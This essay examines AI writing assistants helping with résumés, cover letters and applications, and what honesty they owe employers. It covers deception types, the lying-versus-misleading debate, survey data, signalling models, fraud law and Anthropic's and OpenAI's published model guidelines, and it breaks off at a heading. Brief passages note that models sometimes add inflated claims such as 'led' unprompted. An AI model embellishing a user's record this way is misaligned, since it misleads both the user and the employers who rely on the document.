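# AI Writing Assistants and Honesty Toward the Readers of Résumés, Applications, Grant Proposals and Dating Profiles

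## What readers rely on in a résumé, an application or a profile

AI writing assistants use large language models to draft or revise text on request. People use them for self-presentation documents, in which they describe themselves so that a reader will choose them. These documents include résumés, cover letters, university application essays, grant proposals and dating profiles. Researchers call this kind of help AI-mediated communication, a term that covers the use of any program to modify, augment or generate messages on a person's behalf (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025, *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*).

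A résumé, application or profile written with an AI assistant involves a user, the assistant and a reader. The user wants the job, the place, the grant or the date, and gives the instructions. The user is therefore a principal, someone on whose behalf the assistant acts and whose instructions it gives weight to. The reader is a third party, who is affected by the assistant's work but doesn't instruct it. People disagree about what the assistant owes the reader. Some see the assistant as a writing tool and hold the user alone responsible for any deception. Others think the assistant owes readers some honesty of its own. Others would let the customs of each kind of document decide, since readers expect different things from a dating profile and a grant proposal.

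Employers use an applicant's text to decide whom to invite and whom to reject, but they cannot question the AI assistant that helped write it, never agreed to its help and often do not know about it. They can confirm a degree, but Henle, Dineen and Duffy (2017) point out in *Assessing Intentional Resume Deception* that other details, such as an applicant's share in a project, may be so hard to confirm that employers have to take them at face value.

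An employer with two hundred application letters can't ask most of the applicants follow-up questions, as a lawyer could in court. In a case the US Supreme Court decided in 1973, a lawyer had asked a witness whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The witness answered that his company had once had one, and didn't mention that he had had accounts himself. The Court held that this was not perjury, because the answer was literally true. Alexander and Sherwin (2003) suggest in *Deception in Morality and Law* that courts may be able to use such a narrow rule because the other side can cross-examine.

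### Degrees of departure from the plain record

Suppose an applicant worked in a hotel's bookings office and was one of five people who moved the bookings to new software. She left university a year before finishing her degree, and a later employer dismissed her for lateness. Her application could handle these facts in several ways.

| Term | Meaning | In her application |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Choosing which true facts to state, in what order and in what words | She puts the software project first and her filing duties last. |
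| Puffery | Vague praise that a reasonable reader does not take as a factual claim | "Passionate team player." |
| Omission | Leaving out a fact that bears on the reader's decision | The job that ended in dismissal does not appear. |
| Misleading | Causing a false belief without stating a falsehood, by wording, selection or omission | "Economics, University of Leeds", with no dates, so that the reader assumes a degree. |
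| Embellishment | Stretching a true fact beyond what the evidence supports | "Led the move to new booking software." |
| Fabrication | Stating a fact that has no basis | "BSc in Economics, 2019." |
| Lying | Stating what one believes false in order to be believed | She writes "No" where the form asks whether an employer has ever dismissed her. |

The terms overlap. Her invented degree is both a fabrication and a lie, and any embellishment she knows to be untrue is also a lie. Omission is harder to classify, because most of what a résumé leaves out is ordinary framing. Henle and colleagues divide résumé fraud into fabrication, embellishment and omission, and count only intentional deception. Their definition therefore covers hiding a dismissal for misconduct but not forgetting to mention an irrelevant short-term job.

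According to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies to someone by making a statement the speaker believes to be false, with the intention that the other person believe it. The statement need not be false. An applicant who thinks she failed a certificate exam but claims the certificate anyway has lied, even if she passed. An omission is not a statement, so under this definition it can deceive but cannot be a lie.

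The same entry allows that someone can lie through an intermediary that is not a person, for example by entering false answers at a bank's cash machine. By that reasoning, a user who sends an employer a sentence she knows is false is lying to the employer, even if an assistant wrote it.

An applicant who doesn't check an AI-written draft may make false claims without realising it. Jennifer Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, calls a false claim a "negligent falsehood" when the speaker hasn't taken enough care to find out whether it is true. Her example is a public health official who announces, on hearsay, that infection rates are falling. A bartender who passes on the same rumour to a friend is perhaps not negligent, so how much care a speaker should take depends on their role. An applicant knows whether she led a project, so she has little excuse for not reading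 what she signs. Some philosophers would be stricter and call it a lie to assert, without qualification, something one has no view on.

Puffery gets more lenient treatment, which in law rests mostly on custom. If a seller who paid $8,000 for some goods tells a buyer that they are "worth $10,000", American contract law treats the remark as an opinion that the buyer may not rely on. Alexander and Sherwin find similar tolerance in hiring. They describe a job candidate who wears a much better suit than usual, hides a headache and professes curiosity about municipal bond financing. On a plausible literal reading of the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute for American states, the candidate has committed a series of crimes, but nobody would prosecute because everybody knows that candidates present themselves this way. This tolerance has limits. The law of fraud treats a half-truth like a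 false statement, even though it often lets a party to a deal keep silent. Readers can also allow for puffery only when they know roughly how much to discount.

### Whether misleading is better than lying

An assistant that never states a falsehood avoids the more serious wrong if lying is worse than misleading. But if the two are equally bad, it can still do readers just as much harm with a true but misleading entry such as "Economics, University of Leeds".

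Many moralists have condemned false statements but allowed people to mislead without making one. In a story they like to retell, Saint Athanasius is rowing down a river when his persecutors, who do not recognise him, ask where they can find Athanasius. "He is not far from here," he answers, and they hurry on. Kant saw no wrong in packing one's bags in front of others so that they expect a journey, since they have no right to expect the packing to reveal one's real plans. The reasoning in both cases is that a misled person has drawn their own conclusion and carries some of the responsibility for it.

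Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that, all else being equal, misleading is no better than lying. Outside special contexts such as testimony under oath, she says, a person who feels the need to deceive might as well lie. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, reconstructs her argument. A moral difference would have to come from the outcome, the motive or the method. In matched pairs of cases the outcome and the motive are the same, and the choice between a false sentence and a misleading true one matters about as much as a killer's choice between a gun and a dagger. Alexander and Sherwin dispute the idea that people who are misled bear more responsibility for their mistake than people who are lied to. Understanding a plain assertion also takes inference, they argue, so a person who falls for a hint is no more careless than one who believes a lie, since both have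 applied the normal rules for understanding speech.

Defenders of the distinction between lying and misleading reply that lying damages something people share. Seana Shiffrin, whose case Barber also sets out, argues that moral life depends on a channel of communication in which words are precise and carry authority, and that lies corrupt this channel. Berstler argues in *What's the Good of Language?* that lying is unfair. Words keep their meanings because speakers generally follow a convention of using them truthfully, and the liar benefits from that convention while breaking it, like someone who rides a bus without paying. Misleading is usually wrong too, but it isn't unfair in this way because the misleader follows the convention. Berstler concludes that there is always an extra reason not to lie. Viebahn, replying in *Ethics*, doubts that this account fits people's intuitions, and objects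 that some lies are not unfair in this way and that fairness is not the only morally relevant difference. *Better Lie!* argues that misleading is generally worse than lying, because it relies on the listener to work out an unstated meaning in good faith and so exploits a greater trust.

Barber's own answer is that it is dishonest to *express* something one knows to be untrue, whether by saying it or by hinting at it. On his account, people express something only if they intend the audience to recognise what they are doing, as with a promise or a hint. Scattering a neighbour's rubbish so that he believes there are foxes about is deceptive, but it expresses nothing. By this test, "Led the move" is dishonest, and leaving a job off the list is at most deceptive. The undated university entry is hard to classify because it depends on whether the applicant meant it as a hint.

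People who are misled tend to agree with Saul that misleading is no better than lying. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014) studied the use of true statements to create false impressions in negotiations. In a pilot study of 65 executives, 80 percent considered themselves honest when they did this. In later experiments, the targets judged the tactic as unethical as making false statements, while outside observers judged it less harshly. Negotiators expect some manoeuvring, so the results may not carry over exactly to job applications. But they suggest that a user and an assistant reviewing a draft together will have trouble guessing how an employer would feel about it.

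The case for treating lying as much worse than misleading looks weak in applications. An employer who interviews the wrong person because of a missing date loses as much as one who believed in an invented degree, and the argument that listeners are responsible for their own conclusions is most convincing when they could have asked. The distinction is easier to defend when a form has a direct question and requires a signature, because the applicant has vouched for the exact words.

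### Facts, skill and authorship

So far the deception has concerned what a document states. A reader also learns from how it is written. Consider this letter:

> Dear Sir or Madam,
>
> For three years I have answered customers' complaints at a regional water company, about forty a day. When the company changed its billing system last spring, I wrote the standard replies that eleven of my colleagues still use. Your advertisement asks for someone who can explain a bill to an angry person without making things worse. I would like to do that for your customers.
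>
> Yours faithfully,
> Jan Dekker

The employer will take some facts about Dekker from the text, such as the three years and the forty complaints a day, and will probably also conclude that Dekker writes clearly and keeps an even tone, which matters at least as much for this job. The signature is also an authorship claim, a stated or implied claim that the named person wrote the text.

Suppose that every fact in the letter is true, but that Dekker typed a few notes and an assistant wrote it. If his own prose is muddled, the employer now has a false belief about his skill. If he writes this well but was short of time, the employer is wrong only about who wrote the letter. If he had written it himself and asked the assistant to fix the commas, the employer would be wrong about almost nothing. An employer hiring a lorry driver might not care who wrote it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy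 notes that a speaker can deceive about something other than the content of a statement, for instance by telling the truth in a fake accent. Similarly, a letter written by an assistant can mislead an employer about the applicant's skill even if everything it states is true.

An employer who infers writing skill from a clear cover letter is treating its clarity as a signal, a feature from which readers can infer an unseen quality because people with that quality can produce it more easily. A clear letter used to take a poor writer much longer than a good writer. With an AI assistant, both can write one in a few minutes, so the employer can infer less from it.

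Readers seem to treat AI-assisted words as weaker evidence about the sender, rather than as a reason to think worse of them. In the first of two experiments by Khadpe and colleagues, 119 participants imagined receiving a message from a friend, John, who either apologised or blamed them after a neighbourhood event had gone badly. ChatGPT had generated all the messages, but only some participants saw a label saying that AI had helped with parts of the text. Those who saw the label took the apology as weaker evidence that John was warm, and the blame as weaker evidence that he was cold. In the second experiment, the label lowered ratings of John's warmth when he gave thanks or apologised, but not when he bragged or blamed. Both experiments used imaginary scenarios about character, and an employer judging competence may react differently.

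People had others write for them long before AI. In *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?*, Fang and Lee (2025) define ghostwriting as not crediting contributors to collaborative writing. Whether it deceives anyone depends on what readers expect. Few people who hear a president's speech believe that the president drafted it, whereas academic publishing has rules about whom a paper must list as an author. Writers seem to treat AI as a ghostwriter by default. Fang and Lee report from earlier studies that writers are far less likely to credit an AI than a human collaborator. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites another earlier study, by Draxler and colleagues, which found that people feel little ownership of AI-generated text but still declare themselves its authors.

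Disclosure, meaning telling the reader that AI was used and for what, would make the authorship claim true again. It would also let the reader decide how much to infer about the writer from the prose. (Fang and Lee use "disclosure" only for a plain yes or no and call the details "attribution".) But *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* summarises experiments in which readers trusted a sender less after learning of AI help, which they took as a sign of low effort and insincerity. Fang and Lee's list of likely influences on the decision to disclose includes the chance of detection, the penalty for hiding AI use and how many other people disclose. An applicant who expects her rivals not to disclose has a reason not to disclose either, and the employer cannot tell whether she used AI or wrote every word herself.

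Applicants with educated parents or money for a coach have always had help with their writing, and an AI assistant offers it to people who never did. But a friend who helps usually knows the applicant and can object if she claims to have led a project she didn't lead, while an assistant may have only what the user types. The larger difference is scale. A friend who changes "helped with" to "led" misinforms one employer, but an assistant with the same tendency does so in thousands of applications, and an employer who notices will start to doubt the applicants who really did lead something. As Alexander and Sherwin present him, Mill objected to lying because it wears away the trust on which society depends. They add that individuals cannot be counted on to allow for the cumulative effect of lies that look minor.

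## A résumé line rewritten: from fair emphasis to false claim

A shop assistant spent a year as one of three people who answered her shop's customer email. Over that year monthly complaints fell from 40 to 30, and nobody looked into why. She is now applying for a customer service job and asks an AI assistant to strengthen the résumé line about this work. Each version below goes a little further than the last.

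| Version | Line on the résumé | What a reader would believe | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | "Shop assistant. One of three staff who answered customer email. Monthly complaints went from 40 to 30 during my year." | She shared the email work, and complaints fell while she was there. | Yes |
| Emphasis | "Answered customer email in a team of three during a year when monthly complaints fell by 25 percent." | The same, and email was an important part of her job. | Yes |
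| Implied causation | "Answered customer email. Monthly complaints down 25 percent." | Her replies brought complaints down. | Nobody knows |
| Inflated role | "Managed customer email and cut monthly complaints by 25 percent." | She was in charge of the email work, and the fall was her doing. | The first belief is false and the second has no evidence behind it |
| Invented leadership | "Led a team of three that cut monthly complaints by 25 percent." | Two colleagues reported to her. | No |
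| False job title | "Customer Service Manager. Led a team of three that cut monthly complaints by 25 percent." | The shop appointed her as a manager. | No |

In the emphasis version, she frames the facts by leading with the email work and giving the fall in complaints as a percentage. A quarter sounds more impressive than ten complaints, and a reader can no longer tell whether the shop's complaints fell from 40 to 30 or from 4 to 3. But the conclusion a reader is likely to draw from the line is true.

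She can imply that she caused the fall in complaints just by deleting a few words. Without "in a team of three" and "during a year when", two true statements stand side by side, and résumé readers expect a result to follow from the duty listed before it. But the shop may have changed its courier or sold fewer goods, or the fall may have been chance. If complaints arrive independently at a steady average of 35 a month, one month's count will be at least ten lower than an earlier month's about one time in eight.

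"Managed" has an innocent reading, since people manage their own inboxes, but many employers would take it to mean that she was in charge. "Cut" is harder to excuse, because she is claiming that she caused the fall without knowing that she did. At best, that is what Saul calls a negligent falsehood.

In the version with invented leadership, the accurate number of people, three, makes it easier to believe the false claim that she led them. A former colleague could contradict her, but an employer who phones the shop to confirm her dates may never ask whether she led anyone. The false job title is easier to check because the shop has a record of her real one. It also helps her more, since the new employer will assume that somebody has already judged her fit to manage people.

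Whether a line is fair depends on what happened. If she had rewritten the shop's standard replies in March, and complaints about unclear answers had halved by May, "cut complaints" would be a reasonable summary. An assistant that sees only her notes can't tell these cases apart without asking her, and models sometimes add such claims unprompted.

### Four ways to draw the line

The simplest test accepts a line if every statement in it is literally true. The applicant can apply this test without guessing what a reader will think. It allows the line that implies causation and rejects "led" and the false title. But like the perjury rule in the Swiss bank account case, it permits true words that leave a reader with a false belief. All Daf's *Embellishing Your Resume*, a question-and-answer piece on Jewish ethics, sets a stricter rule. Job seekers may make a true statement that flatters them,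 such as naming their college without adding that they came last in the class, but they may not make statements that are likely to mislead. Under that rule, the shop assistant could report the 25 percent fall, but she couldn't word the line to suggest that she caused it.

Another test is whether she could defend the line in an interview. Seglin (2017) describes an applicant whose résumé led an interviewer to believe she was a manager. When the interviewer asked whether she had a management role in her current job, she said no. The interview ended there and she didn't get the job. If an employer asked the shop assistant how she had brought complaints down, her truthful answer would be that she had answered emails with two colleagues and didn't know why complaints fell.

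The interview test works only if she answers truthfully, because a confident applicant can defend a false line with more lies. Henle and colleagues surveyed 262 working adults who had recently changed jobs and found that those who embellished their résumés also tended to embellish their interview answers, with a correlation of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Both measures come from the same people's answers to one questionnaire, which may exaggerate the link, but given this result, employers have little reason to expect an interview to expose every inflated line.

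Employers might prefer to ask whether the reader would object on learning the facts. The line first fails this test when it implies causation. An employer who picked her for the 25 percent would probably feel misled on hearing that nobody knew the cause. Negotiation experiments by Rogers and colleagues support that guess, since the people who were misled by true statements judged them as harshly as lies. But the test can be too strict. An employer might also object to learning that she hopes to move abroad in two years, which applicants don't have to volunteer. The test is more reasonable if it covers only what the reader concluded from the line itself.

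The remaining test is custom, meaning whether readers of résumés already allow for this kind of exaggeration. In The New Social Worker, a student called André tells his friend Fama that everyone embellishes and that employers know it. If employers already read "managed" as "worked on", the word deceives nobody. Custom is a much weaker excuse for an inflated job title, because readers take titles as fact.

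| Version | Literal truth | Truthful answers in an interview | Reader's objection | Custom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes, though a sceptical reader may undervalue it |
| Emphasis | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Implied causation | Passes | Doubtful | Fails | Passes |
| Inflated role | "Managed" is arguable, "cut" fails | Fails | Fails | Doubtful |
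| Invented leadership | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| False job title | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The tests give different results only for the lines with implied causation and the inflated role. The reader's objection is the best guide for those two. The literal-truth test leaves out what the employer will believe, and the custom test depends on the applicant's estimate of how sceptical employers are, and she gains from a generous estimate. She would also lose little by following the stricter test. If she puts back "in a team of three during a year when", she keeps the 25 percent and the employer can judge how much of it to credit to her.

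### How many applicants deceive

Most figures on résumé deception come from applicants' own admissions. Henle and colleagues gave a questionnaire on intentional deception to three U.S. groups: 194 business students, another 176 business students, and 262 working adults. Averaged across the groups, 72 percent admitted to embellishment, 61 percent to omission, and 31 percent to fabrication.

Those percentages include anyone who had done such a thing to at least some extent. People answered on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"), and the average embellishment score in the two later groups was about 2 ("to hardly any extent"). Many of the 72 percent therefore seem to have exaggerated only slightly.

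The same research shows how hard it is to classify lines like "Managed customer email". Before the surveys, 120 students rated how well each questionnaire item fitted the definitions of fabrication, embellishment and omission. In their ratings, distorting one's qualifications to match a job's requirements fitted fabrication and embellishment almost equally well. Presenting a team's accomplishments as mainly one's own looked like embellishment to them. But in the first group of job seekers, answers to that item were more closely related to answers about fabrication, although the pattern was weak.

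Fabrication also seems to matter most to employers. Among the working adults, all three kinds of deception were associated with poorer self-reported job performance and more self-reported misconduct at work. When Henle and colleagues analysed the three together and controlled for deception in interviews, only fabrication still predicted either outcome.

Some applicants will claim almost any skill an advertisement asks for. In a case Henle and colleagues retell, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey advertised in the early 1990s for an electrician with experience of the Sontag connector, which does not exist. The agency received 170 résumés from people who said they were familiar with the connector, and 55 of them claimed to be certified or licensed to operate it.

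The chance of exposure affects what people lie about. Guillory and Hancock (2012), in *The Effect of Linkedin on Deception in Resumes*, asked 119 undergraduates to write a résumé for a well-paid consulting job. Some wrote an ordinary résumé, some a private LinkedIn profile, and some a public one. The students then marked anything in their own résumés that could create a false belief. About 92 percent marked at least one item, and the average was 2.87. One student had written that she organised a museum's spring benefit when she had helped the staff who organised it, an exaggeration similar to the shop assistant's "managed".

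Public profiles contained about as many lies as the others, but on different subjects. Students with public profiles told fewer lies about their responsibilities (0.39 on average, against 0.64) and more about their interests (0.37 against 0.10). Former colleagues can see a public profile and contradict a false claim about duties, while hardly anyone can disprove a claimed love of travel. The difference in lies about responsibilities was small and only just statistically significant. The 92 percent figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary applications, because Guillory and Hancock set requirements that the students would struggle to meet and offered $100 for the best-fitting résumé.

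Commercial surveys give lower figures. PCMA, an association for event planners, reports a survey of 2,000 US candidates by Resume Builder, a site with a commercial interest in how applicants feel about their résumés. One in four said they had lied on theirs, most often about years of experience. In *Survey*, an article in the accounting trade magazine CPA Practice Advisor, one in five US workers admitted to a lie in the past year. The two surveys contradict each other about age. In the Resume Builder survey, Generation Z (the youngest workers) admitted to lying less often than Generation X, at about 20 percent compared with 27 percent. In the other, Generation Z admitted to it roughly three times as often.

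Earlier estimates vary just as much. *Become a Resume Lie Detector* (2012), by the American employment law firm Fisher Phillips, lists figures ranging from 30 percent of applicants lying to 80 percent of résumés being at least "misleading". Much of this spread probably comes from differences in the question asked, since few applicants have invented a degree but almost all have written something that could create a false belief.

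### The argument that honesty misleads

Manne (2017), in *Envy pushes job seekers to fake their résumés*, reports University at Buffalo research finding that people may falsify their résumés when their search drags on or when they see their peers getting hired. An ethics textbook from Saylor Academy discusses whether an applicant has to stretch her qualifications "just to get a fair shake" if everyone else does. It quotes the website Fakeresume.com, which promoted its tricks by telling visitors that over 53 percent of job seekers lied and asking whether they could risk not knowing them.

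The argument is better than the excuse that everybody does it. If employers assume that applicants exaggerate, they will discount plain statements along with inflated ones and believe less than the truth. The honest applicant then leaves them with a false belief that puts her at a disadvantage.

In her 1978 book *Lying*, the philosopher Sissela Bok examined the same reasoning in people who write recommendation letters. They think an inflated letter "helps someone, while injuring no one in particular" (quoted in Penn State's *Grade Inflation and Letters of Recommendation*) and offsets the inflation in other writers' letters. A teacher who calls a good student "good" while everyone else writes "outstanding" unintentionally harms that student. Salon's *Recommendation wars* (1998) reports that the law professor Stephen Carter found two letters in which the same colleague had called two different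 students the brightest in one class. Carter concluded that the only rational course was to discount both letters entirely.

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines lying by the accepted meaning of the words and deception by how the audience interprets them, so a lie need not deceive. "Managed customer email" could be a lie that fools nobody, while the plain version could leave a sceptical employer with too low an opinion of the shop assistant.

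Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008) uses a mathematical model to show how inflation can persist even when readers see through it. A sender knows her own quality and makes a claim about it to a receiver, who then decides how to treat her. She wants the receiver to think she is better than she is. Lying burdens her, whether through the risk of a penalty, the effort of faking evidence or discomfort, and each further step away from the truth adds more to the burden than the last. In the model, almost every sender exaggerates. The receiver expects this and adjusts, so on average the exaggeration doesn't deceive the receiver.

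Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, give a version that is simple enough to work through with numbers. Suppose applicants state how many customer emails they answered a day. One applicant answered 50 and would like the employer to believe 70. Her loss, which she wants to keep as small as possible, is:

(employer's belief − 70)² + 2 × (her claim − 50)²

The first part grows as the employer's belief falls further below what the applicant wants it to be. The second is the penalty for lying, and the 2 sets its weight. In this version, applicants inflate their claims by roughly the gain they want divided by the weight on lying, here 20 ÷ 2 = 10. The employer has learned this and subtracts 10 from every claim.

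| She claims | Employer believes | Loss from the belief | Loss from lying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (the truth) | 40 | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| 60 | 50 | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| 70 | 60 | 100 | 800 | 900 |

Her best choice is to claim 60, which leads the employer to believe the correct figure, 50. If she tells the truth, the employer believes 40. Yet the custom of inflating does her no good, because if every applicant told the truth and employers believed them, the employer would still believe 50 and her loss would be only 400. But that arrangement would not last, because she would do better to claim about 57 if the employer believed every word. Other applicants would do the same, and employers would learn to discount their claims.

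When claims have an upper limit, applicants near the top run out of room to exaggerate. In Kartik's model they make the same top claims and the reader can't tell them apart, which is what happened to Carter with his two brightest students. More applicants do this as lying gets easier. An AI assistant that produces a convincing exaggeration in seconds could make résumés less informative even if employers adjusted perfectly for exaggeration.

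#### Why the argument falls short

Every employer in the table subtracts exactly 10, but real readers differ widely. Christoph Guttentag, then director of undergraduate admissions at Duke University, told Salon that after 10,000 recommendation letters a reader can tell a really outstanding student from a teacher's puffery. Someone who hires one assistant every few years lacks that practice. Even professional interviewers seem to vary. HR Magazine's *Truth About Lies* (2004) describes research suggesting that reminding interviewers how common lies are may change how hard they look for them, so they evidently don't all apply a steady discount.

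Kartik and colleagues also consider a case where some readers believe everything, the sender faces no penalty for lying, and she cares about the average impression she makes. She exaggerates by the average gain she wants divided by the share of readers who are naive. Suppose the applicant who answered 50 emails a day wants employers to believe 60 on average. If half of them are naive, she claims 70, which the naive half believe while the others work out that the truth is 50. If only a fifth are naive, she claims 100. Each naive reader is therefore deceived more when there are fewer of them. Kartik and colleagues had financial analysts in mind, and the model fits job applications only roughly, since an applicant needs a single offer more than a good average impression. But it shows that a custom which experienced readers understand can still deceive the others.

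Not all applicants know the custom either. Bok told Salon that treating recommendations as a game "works for the people who know it's a game" and is worse for those who blunder into it. In The New Social Worker's example, Fama grew up in a culture that values humility and doesn't want to brag. An employer who discounts her résumé as heavily as André's will rank her below him even if their records are identical. Bok also answers the claim that inflated praise injures no one in particular. Penn State's *The Paradox of Praise* quotes her as saying that it injures those who do not get such help, and does so "in a haphazard and inequitable way".

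At most, the argument from inflation also defends the word "managed", and only weakly where the employer may be new to hiring. Readers can discount "excellent" or "managed" because these words allow for degrees, but the shop either gave the assistant the title "Customer Service Manager" or didn't. An applicant who fears that employers will undervalue her would do better to give concrete details than to exaggerate. Guttentag calls an anecdote the "golden key" to a recommendation letter, because detail makes praise believable. The shop assistant can give the real numbers, the size of the team and an example of a reply she wrote, all of which an employer can ask her about.

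### When a false claim becomes fraud

*R v Andrewes*, the leading English case on résumé fraud, concerns a man who lied to get a job and then did it well. In 2004 Jon Andrewes applied to be chief executive of St Margaret's Hospice, a charity in Taunton. The hospice required a degree and ten years of management experience. According to the judgment by Hodge and Burrows (2022), he falsely claimed two degrees from Bristol, an MBA from Edinburgh and a doctorate in progress at Plymouth. He also claimed to have been a chief executive or managing director since 1985, but he had worked for two local councils for part of that time, and the management experience he claimed was false or inflated. By signing the form he confirmed that it was correct.

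He ran the hospice until 2015, and his annual reviews rated him strong or outstanding. In 2006 he told staff he had finished the doctorate and insisted they call him Dr Andrewes. He used similar lies to win paid posts on the boards of two National Health Service trusts. He pleaded guilty in 2017 to obtaining a pecuniary advantage by deception and to two counts of fraud, and received two years in prison. The sentencing judge accepted that he had probably worked hard but said his dishonesty had denied the posts to other people.

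The UK Supreme Court had to decide how much of his pay the state could take. Prosecutors wanted to confiscate all his earnings after tax, about £643,600, while the Court of Appeal had allowed no confiscation because he had done the work. The judges chose a "middle way", according to the press summary of *R v Andrewes* (2022), under which a court should take the difference between what the fraudster earned and what he would have earned without the fraud. For Andrewes that was £244,568. He had only £96,737 available, so the Court ordered him to pay that amount.

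The judges made an exception for work that is illegal without the qualification. A surgeon who operates without the required qualifications, for example, could lose all of their earnings. The law does not stop an unqualified person from running a hospice.

If the shop assistant's false title won her a job that paid £4,000 a year more after tax than she could otherwise have earned, a court that convicted her of fraud would start from that £4,000. Section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006 covers statements that are "untrue or misleading" if the person knows that they are, or might be, and acts dishonestly to make a gain or cause a loss. A literally true line can therefore still be fraud, though a prosecution over "Monthly complaints down 25 percent" is hard to imagine.

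In the United States, an employee caught lying on a résumé is more likely to lose the job than to be charged with a crime. Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid, including a lie told years earlier. Henle and colleagues mention David Tovar, a vice president at Walmart, who resigned after the company found that he had never earned the degree on his résumé. Bioethics Today's *Lying on CVs is More Common Than You Might Think* describes Marilee Jones, who worked in admissions at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for 28 years and became dean. After the university received a tip, she admitted that she had made up her degrees, which nobody had checked when it hired her.

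A lie on a résumé can also weaken an employee's case against the employer. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co.* (1995), an employer dismissed a woman, allegedly because of her age, and later discovered misconduct that would have justified dismissing her. The US Supreme Court held that she could still sue for discrimination, but that she could not normally get her job back and would generally receive lost pay only up to the day the employer discovered the misconduct. Lower courts have applied the same rule to employees who lied on their applications.

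The California Supreme Court also considered the responsibility of people who write on someone else's behalf in a 1997 case. School officials had written letters warmly recommending a former colleague without mentioning allegations of sexual misconduct against him. Another school hired him, and a 13-year-old pupil there accused him of molesting her. The court ruled that the officials could be liable to the pupil, even though she had never read their letters.

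## What Anthropic, OpenAI and other providers tell their assistants to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents describing how they want their AI models to behave. Anthropic uses its document, called a constitution, to train its Claude models. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT to follow its document, called the Model Spec.

Anthropic and OpenAI take different approaches to protecting employers from deceptive résumés. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the possible harm of a deceptive résumé against the benefits of helping. OpenAI gives its models a default rule against misleading people, which users can lift, and a ban on facilitating illicit behaviour that applies whatever the user says. Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as the documents describe.

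### Why Claude's honesty rules do not cover a résumé

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people apply to themselves. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing gift, or mislead a user through technically true statements, selective emphasis or hints. If the shop assistant asked whether her replies had brought complaints down, Claude could not tell her that they had, or put the two facts side by side to make her think so.

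Claude's honesty principles do not protect an employer who reads a résumé Claude helped write. Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with", and it is not interacting with the employer. Askell and colleagues add that the principles "solely pertain to Claude's own assertions", so they do not determine whether Claude should help a user deceive someone else.

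Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones. A sincere assertion is a claim the speaker puts forward as true. A performative assertion is one that both parties know doesn't directly express the speaker's own views. Someone who asks for a persuasive essay knows it may not match Claude's considered opinion, so Claude isn't lying when it writes one. By the same reasoning, Claude doesn't lie to a shop assistant when it drafts "I led a team of three" for her cover letter, because both of them know that "I" means her.

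When she sends the letter, though, she sincerely asserts that sentence to an employer who knows nothing about the arrangement. Claude did not lie to its user, because its draft was performative, but the employer can still end up with a false belief.

In the constitution, Askell and colleagues define deception as attempting to create false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. Anthropic applies this definition to what Claude tells people in a conversation, not to what a user tells an employer with Claude's help. But it would fit the employer's case well, because it is close to asking whether the reader would object on learning the facts, the test that worked best for the shop assistant's borderline lines.

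Anthropic judges help with deception by the harm it could do, because an honesty rule covering every text Claude writes would discourage one-sided material for debate practice and the deceptive scenarios that researchers build to test AI systems.

### How Claude should weigh a deceptive document

Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who follows a client's wishes but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. They do not want Claude to produce "artifacts" (such as essays, code and summaries) that are deceptive or harmful, or to help people who are trying to do so. A résumé would also count as an artifact, although their guidance on honesty and harm includes no example about résumés or cover letters.

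Askell and colleagues tell Claude to weigh benefits and costs and make a judgement call, although their wording about artifacts sounds like a flat ban. They keep absolute prohibitions for a short list of extreme cases, such as serious help with weapons capable of mass casualties, and the list does not include deceiving an employer.

Claude's responsibility also depends on who had the idea. Askell and colleagues generally hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own judgement than for what a user or business customer explicitly asked for. Similarly, a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unasked is more to blame than one who does it on the client's instructions. Askell and colleagues also treat harm that Claude causes directly as worse than harm that someone else freely chooses to cause with its help, just as a locksmith who breaks into a house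 is more to blame than one who taught the burglar to pick locks.

If the shop assistant asks only for a stronger line and Claude adds "led", that is worse than adding the word at her request. She may not notice the change. If she asks for the word knowing it is false, she carries more of the blame, but Claude has still helped make a deceptive document.

The constitution lists several factors that affect how much weight a possible harm deserves. Suppose the shop assistant took two university courses in economics and tells Claude to list a degree. The factors would apply roughly as follows.

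| Factor | The degree she never earned |
|---|---|
| How likely the harm is | Very likely, since the entry is there to make an employer believe it |
| What difference Claude's help makes | Very little, because she could type the entry herself |
| How severe and reversible the harm is | Usually moderate, though the candidate who lost the job may never get it back |
| How many people it affects | One employer and the other applicants, or many more if Claude does this for everyone who asks |
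| Who directly causes it | She does, by sending the résumé |
| Whether anyone consented | The employer did not |
| How far Claude is responsible | Partly, because she told it the truth |
| How vulnerable the people involved are | Not very in a shop, more so if the job were in a care home |

Two of these factors favour helping her, because she could write the entry without Claude and she is the one who sends it. But both would also favour helping with almost any written lie. There is also little benefit to weigh against the harm, because she would gain from the false degree only by harming the employer and the other applicants, so Claude should decline. The same factors give no clear answer for "managed customer email", because many employers would not mind the word "managed".

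The answer would also change if she had lied to Claude. An assistant usually cannot check what a user says about her past. Askell and colleagues write that a user who gives false context to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for the result, and that Claude behaves reasonably if it acts on a sensible reading of what it knows. If she simply writes "BSc in Economics, 2019" in her notes, Claude has no reason to doubt it.

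#### Imagining a thousand users

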